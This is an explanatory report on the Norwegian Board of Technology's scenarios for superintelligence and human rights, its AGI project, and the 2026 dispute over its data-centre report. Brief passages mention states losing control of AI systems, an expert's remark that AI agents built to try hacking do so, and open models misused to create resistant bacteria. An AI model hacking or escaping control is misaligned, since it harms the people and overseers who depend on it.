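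Court review is strongest in this scenario. In Norway, every use of superintelligence must be open to review by an independent court, and people can complain and seek compensation at local, regional and global level. But the scenario does not cover how the courts came to understand the decisions. The systems are too opaque for judges when states control them, and an international agreement would not make them clearer. An agreement could forbid the use of systems that nobody can explain, but Norway would then have to give up some of the benefits described in the scenario.

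**Nobody in control.** Open and leaked models have spread to companies, criminals, activists and intelligence services. One system develops an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, and others use the same model to create resistant bacteria. Norway still has laws and courts, but a judgment means little if the state cannot enforce it or even find out who is behind a system. Wealthy people buy private protection, while everyone else has legal rights they cannot enforce.

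In all four scenarios, court review depends on having someone to hold responsible and on being able to understand the decision. The scenarios differ in whether someone can be held responsible, but they leave the problem of understanding decisions largely unsolved. Research on making AI systems explainable could therefore matter as much for the right to court review as who owns the systems.

### Six conclusions without an addressee

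In its English summary of the report, the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Superintelligens, makt og menneskerettigheter* lists six conclusions:

- Human rights need a responsible actor with legal obligations to control superintelligence.
- A shift of power from states to companies weakens those rights.
- Depending on commercially controlled superintelligence for critical services may weaken democracy and national security.
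- State control may make the state too powerful.
- Global cooperation is becoming more important, because individual states probably cannot regulate superintelligence alone.
- Keeping control of complex AI systems is a key challenge, and meeting it takes systems that others can audit, dispersed power, transparency and effective enforcement of the law.

After the scenario with companies in control, the board and NIM call state control crucial, but they end the next scenario by warning that a state with superintelligence would endanger democracy. Global control comes out best, and it is also the outcome Norway can do least to bring about.

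Unlike the 2024 recommendations, the six conclusions name no Norwegian institution, so they fall short of Tennøe's wish for advice that specifies who should do what. That may be reasonable for a technology that does not exist yet, but the warning about dependence applies to services Norway is buying now. It could easily have been connected to the 2024 proposals for Norwegian language models and computing power.

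### General AI and the debate about slowing down

The board had raised the prospect of human-level AI at the start of 2025. The first trend in its *Tech Trends for the Norwegian Parliament 2025* (2025) was AI that can reason, plan and act, which the board took as a sign that AGI "may be just a few years away". Another was a growing split between the EU, which prioritised online safety and secure AI, and the United States, which abandoned regulation to secure technological dominance. The EU has since decided to postpone parts of its AI Act, which makes that contrast less sharp. The 2026 edition focuses on great-power rivalry, which is close to the superintelligence report's concern about dependence.

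In May 2025 the board began a separate project on AGI. It planned to produce a working definition, a brief report and scenarios for areas such as research, health care, public administration and national security. It would draw on an expert group and on workshops for stakeholders and citizens. The board noted that some experts expected AGI within a few years while others thought it would require major scientific breakthroughs. It argued that Norway should prepare either way.

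The project was due to end in October 2026, according to EPTA's *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence*. In late November, the board's English publications list still had no report from the project, though the board publishes some reports only in Norwegian.

*KI-toppsjefar fryktar utviklinga* (Kræmer and Rønning, 2026), an article for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, reported that Amodei had called for slower AI development in September 2026 and that Altman and Musk had backed him. Tore Wig, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, wanted states to regulate the companies because he did not expect them to restrain themselves in such an intense race. He thought the end of human civilisation was unlikely, but compared the risk to a 10% chance of getting cancer within a year, which anyone would take seriously.

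Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, agreed with much of this but thought people exaggerated when they attributed almost human qualities to AI agents. He pointed out that developers build the agents to cooperate and to try to hack, so it is not very surprising when they do. His objection also applies to parts of the superintelligence report, such as the question of whether a superintelligence should have the vote or freedom of expression.

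Tennøe's article on Digi.no that October was about data centres rather than slowing AI. The report he had introduced ten months earlier describes the 2023 call for a pause and an October 2025 call, with more than 70,000 signatures, to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The board and NIM endorse neither call. But human rights fare best in the only scenario where the great powers agree to slow down, which they do only after losing control of their systems.

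## Why did the board's 2026 report on data centres cause a dispute?

In September 2025 a new expert group met at the Norwegian Board of Technology to study data centres, which house the servers that run cloud services and AI models. The board's project description, *Datasentre i Norge*, promised a report with policy recommendations by summer 2026. The board had still not published the report on 29 September 2026, when the broadcaster NRK covered the main findings all day, working from a summary.

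According to the summary, data centres take a large share of Norway's scarce grid capacity, employ few people once they are running and create much less value than traditional industry. Bredin and Løndal reported in *Ny rapport* (2026) that the left-wing party Rødt and an industry association at the Herøya industrial area in Telemark called for stricter regulation. NRK had to correct its story, which had said that nine in ten data centres had foreign owners. The finding was that foreigners own 90% of the *capacity*.

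The next day, Reynir Jóhannesson, head of the trade body Norsk Datasenterindustri (NDI), objected that the board was using outdated figures and that nobody could see its calculations, according to Resvoll (2026), in *Datasenterindustrien slakter Teknologirådet*. The editor of the trade paper Computerworld agreed. Meese (2026), in *Om Teknologirådets «hemmelige» rapport*, blamed both the board and NRK for a debate without real opposing voices, since nobody can argue against a report they haven't seen.

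The board published the full report in the week of 5 October. Tennøe then told NRK that the board was open about all its sources and calculations. That was true by then, but the complaint was about the previous week, when politicians were already demanding action before the full report was out. The early release brought the findings a day of national attention, but it also gave opponents a fair complaint, regardless of whether the findings were right.

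The dispute got worse on 26 October, when Stein Jacob Frisch argued that the government should close the board, citing new Statistics Norway figures on what data centres contribute to the economy. Frisch is a partner in a public relations agency and has worked closely with data centre companies for eight years. Tennøe replied on 30 October, defending both the report and the board.

### The argument about priorities

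The report starts with how Norway distributes access to the electricity grid. Statnett, the state-owned grid operator, gives capacity to the most mature projects. Data centres do well under this rule because their owners have capital and can build quickly. Nobody asks whether Norway would benefit more from giving the same capacity to a factory or to a different data centre.

According to the draft, data centres had 964 megawatts (MW) of connected capacity in 2026, up from 135 MW in 2019, and another 4,220 MW was reserved for the period to 2035. Their share of all reserved capacity was 40% when the project began and 47% in the draft. Tennøe wrote at the end of October that it was over 50%.

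Øivind A. Nilsen, an economics professor in the expert group, gave the example of two projects that each request 100 MW. One creates few jobs and has little strategic value, while the other gives Norway important AI capacity or makes the country more resilient. *Foreign companies dominate data centre capacity* (2026), an article from Nilsen's business school, NHH, quotes him asking whether the power system should treat the two projects equally. Under the present rule, they are treated equally if they are equally mature.

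The group assessed four kinds of societal benefit:

- local and national value creation
- contributions to the energy system, such as surplus heat and reserve power
- the use of land and water
- strategic capacity and digital sovereignty, meaning Norway's control over the computing it depends on.

The last of these is close to the board's 2024 call for national computing power. It also explains why the group cares who owns the data centres, since one in Norway is not necessarily under Norwegian control if its owner has to obey American law.

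The report does not make a case for stopping construction, though some politicians drew that conclusion from its summary. Haraldsen, a Computerworld commentator and self-employed consultant on strategy and digitalisation, made this point most clearly in *Teknologirådets rapport gir ikke grunnlag for datasenterstopp* (2026). He read the report as an attack on the government's 2025 data centre strategy, which he thought was already out of date. He also drew attention to a distinction the headlines had missed, between owning a data centre, operating it and selling services that use its computing power. Selling services creates most of the value, so a country can host many servers and earn little from them.

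### Half of Norway's hydropower, or 8 TWh?

Øystein Eriksen Søreide called the full report a "scare report". He leads Abelia, the employers' association for technology companies, whose members include businesses that build and use data centres. *Abelia og Norsk Datasenterindustri kritiserer Teknologirådet* (Wilhelmsen and Andreassen, 2026) reports that his main example was the statement that data centres could in theory use over half of Norway's hydropower in 2036. Søreide preferred the energy regulator NVE's forecast that data centres' consumption will grow from about 3 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year to 8 TWh in 2030. He did not consider this growth dramatic, because power-intensive industry already uses more than 35 TWh.

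Counting the projects in Statnett's queue can give a number like the one Søreide disliked. In September, about 8,800 MW of data centre projects were waiting there, which brings the total to roughly 14,000 MW when added to the connected and reserved capacity. NVE's *Metode for framskriving av strømforbruk i datasentre* (2026) assumes that data centres use 70% of their capacity on average, which would give about 86 TWh a year. Norway's hydropower plants produce somewhat under 140 TWh in a normal year.

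But this assumes that every project gets built, and nobody expects that. Nilsen himself said many of the projects in the queue would never happen. Jóhannesson has pointed out that joining the queue is free (Valle, 2026, *Datasenterindustrien om strømkøen*). NVE leaves the queue out of its forecast. It counts a project with reserved capacity at 25% of its planned consumption, rising to 50% once the owner has decided to invest and 75% once construction has started.

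Søreide's comparison is also flawed, because the two numbers are for different years. NVE estimates that it takes five years on average from a reservation to the first finished stage, and another three to five years to reach full operation. Most of the reservations date from 2024 to 2026, so most of that consumption would come after 2030, the year the forecast covers.

The consulting firm Menon analysed data centres' power use for the government. In its three scenarios, they use between 17 and 37 TWh in 2035, according to Digi.no's *Rapport* (2026). The top of that range is far below half of Norway's hydropower, but it would be hard to call undramatic, since it is about what power-intensive industry uses now.

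Tennøe answered Søreide by pointing to the past forecasts of NVE, the regulator. In 2024 NVE did not expect data centres to reach 4 TWh before 2030, but they already used 3.3 TWh in 2025. This is a good reason to treat the 8 TWh figure for 2030 as uncertain, though it could turn out to be too high. Consumption grew by nearly 60% in 2025 but by only 7.8% in the first eight months of 2026, judging by the meter readings in Digi.no's *Datasentrenes strømforbruk er nesten firedoblet på tre år*. Reaching 8 TWh by 2030 would require growth of about 20% a year.

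The same readings show that data centres drew 370 MW on average in August, under 40% of their connected capacity. NVE's figure of 70% may be too high, unless the newer centres are still filling up.

### Value per megawatt-hour

Frisch's main objection was about value creation (roughly, the wages, profits and taxes a business generates) per megawatt-hour of electricity used. The report relied on figures for 2023, when power-intensive industry was far ahead of data centres on this measure. About two weeks after the report was published, Statistics Norway added figures for 2024. According to Frisch, the figure for data centres had risen by 41% and was just below the one for industry. He thought this removed the whole basis for the board's main conclusion.

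Neither man gave the amounts in kroner, but the percentages allow a rough comparison. If industry's value per MWh in 2024 is set at 100 and "just below" means 95 to 99, data centres were at 67 to 70 the year before. Measured against industry's 2024 level, the gap has shrunk from around 30% to a few per cent.

This holds only if the 41% is growth in value per MWh. Data centres used 1.36 TWh in 2023 and 1.97 TWh in 2024, an increase of 45%. If total value grew by 41%, value per MWh fell by about 3%, and data centres could have caught up with industry only if industry's value per MWh fell further. Both men treat the figure as comparable with industry's, and Tennøe discusses it as value per unit of electricity, so it is much more likely to be growth per MWh. In that case, total value roughly doubled in a year.

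Tennøe replied that industry was still ahead, though its lead had shrunk, that the numbers vary from year to year, and that this was one data point among several. He is right about the report, because its case for setting priorities would hold even if data centres were slightly better than smelters. But the summary in September had told the public that data centres create considerably less value than traditional industry, and on the new figures that is no longer true per MWh. Frisch refuted that claim but was wrong to think he had refuted the report as a whole. The project was already months behind schedule, so if the board knew that new figures were coming, it would have lost little by waiting for them.

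According to Menon, data centres created 3.2 billion kroner of value from 3.2 TWh in 2025, or about 1,000 kroner per MWh. Its 2035 scenarios, which range from 16 billion to 37 billion kroner, give almost the same value per MWh. Menon therefore expects the industry to become much bigger without creating much more value per unit of power.

An average also hides large differences between data centres. Sævold (2026), in *Nkom-rapport*, reported on a study by the communications authority, which found that four cryptocurrency miners used around 40% of the data centres' electricity in 2025. Seglsten (2026), in *Dette betalte datasenterselskapene i skatt*, found that fewer than half of the data centre companies paid corporate tax in 2024, and that miners made several of the largest payments. These findings support Tennøe's remark that the tax base is narrow. They also make it harder to say which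 data centres are useful, or to conclude that mining lowers the average and that cloud and AI centres are worth much more.

Frisch had two further complaints about the calculation. One was that the comparison left out the subsidised power that traditional industry gets and how little electricity tax it pays. Tennøe didn't answer this complaint, but it deserves an answer because a subsidy is part of what society pays for the value it gets back.

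The other was about suppliers. Frisch noted that suppliers account for about 88% of the jobs in oil and gas, and he expected data centres to keep their suppliers busy because servers need replacing every three to five years. But much of the money for new servers goes to foreign chip makers, so the comparison with oil and gas favours data centres. Tennøe pointed instead to the number and type of permanent jobs. Statistics Norway counted 677 people working directly in the data centre industry in 2024.

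A study by the research institute Sintef and the university NTNU supported the board's view of local benefits, finding that data centres create less local value than power-intensive industry (described in Resvoll, 2026, *Rapport*). Two members of the board's expert group work at those institutions, so the study isn't entirely independent evidence.

### Foreign money, then and now

According to the report, foreign owners hold 90.6% of data centre capacity, and Menon links 94% of the industry's value creation to foreign owners. Norwegians mostly own the smaller centres. Frisch thought the board was treating a normal stage of development as a problem. He wrote that foreign investors put up 92% of the money for Norsk Hydro in 1905, and that a board with the same attitude would have opposed the company then. American capital also paid for the start of the oil industry, he wrote, and data centre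 founders had tried hard to find Norwegian investors and failed.

Tennøe accepted the history but added that Norway had set conditions on foreign investment to keep some of the value in the country. When foreign companies bought up Norwegian waterfalls, the Storting passed licensing laws and gave the state a right to take over the power plants once their licences ran out. In oil and gas, it demanded Norwegian participation, transfer of skills and the use of Norwegian suppliers.

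This is Tennøe's best reply, because it uses Frisch's own examples to support what the report recommends considering, and it is hard to claim that the conditions ruined either industry. The parallel isn't perfect, since a company can build its next data centre in Sweden, while a waterfall cannot move. Tennøe answered that other countries are becoming stricter too. Denmark has temporarily stopped all new grid connections, Finland has removed its tax advantages, and Ireland requires new data centres to bring their own power production. Norway should expect more applicants if it alone sets no conditions.

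### Hydrogen and batteries

Frisch also attacked the board's record. In 2021 the board said that Norway was well placed to develop a substantial hydrogen industry, and in 2022 it argued that batteries were among the country's most promising opportunities for green industry. Tennøe did not address this criticism in his reply.

Frisch has a point. NVE uses the same two industries, hydrogen and batteries, as examples of great optimism followed by cancelled and postponed projects. Two overly hopeful reports don't show that a critical one is wrong, but they are a reason to be careful when the board judges which industries have a future. NVE makes the comparison to explain why it doesn't expect every planned data centre to be built, and adds that many of the data centre plans from 2019 came to nothing. This counts against the figure for half of Norway's hydropower, but has little to do with whether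 Norway should choose between projects that are ready to build.

### The missing priority rules

The October report was meant as a basis for later proposals. Tennøe wrote that the expert group would suggest a way of setting priorities before the end of the year. By early December there was no news of it.

In *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)*, a committee of the Storting considered a proposal for a national licensing system that would require data centres to benefit society, be open about their owners and customers, and use their waste heat. In March, according to Tennøe, a majority in the Storting asked the government to assess the societal benefit of new data centres.

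Strandskog (2026), a director at NHO, the employers' confederation that Abelia belongs to, argued in *Datasenterkøen kan ryddes allerede nå* that maturity requirements and a fee for joining the queue could clear it within months, whereas a licensing system would take years. A fee would probably remove many speculative projects. But it would not help with Nilsen's two serious projects, and it would favour whoever has the most capital, which is what the expert group objects to in the present system.

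The group has to decide how much each criterion counts, which is harder than listing them. For example, a cryptocurrency mine might pay tax and switch off when power is scarce, but do nothing for digital sovereignty. An AI centre might offer computing power to Norwegian researchers and send its profits abroad.

The expert group also has a potential conflict of interest. Sverre Gotaas, who chairs the board and sits in the group, runs Herøya Industripark, and the industry association at Herøya was among the first to demand stricter rules. That doesn't discredit the work, which he shared with four professors and researchers and a manager from the national supercomputing service. But readers who discount Frisch because of his clients should apply the same test to the ranking of power users that Gotaas helped write.
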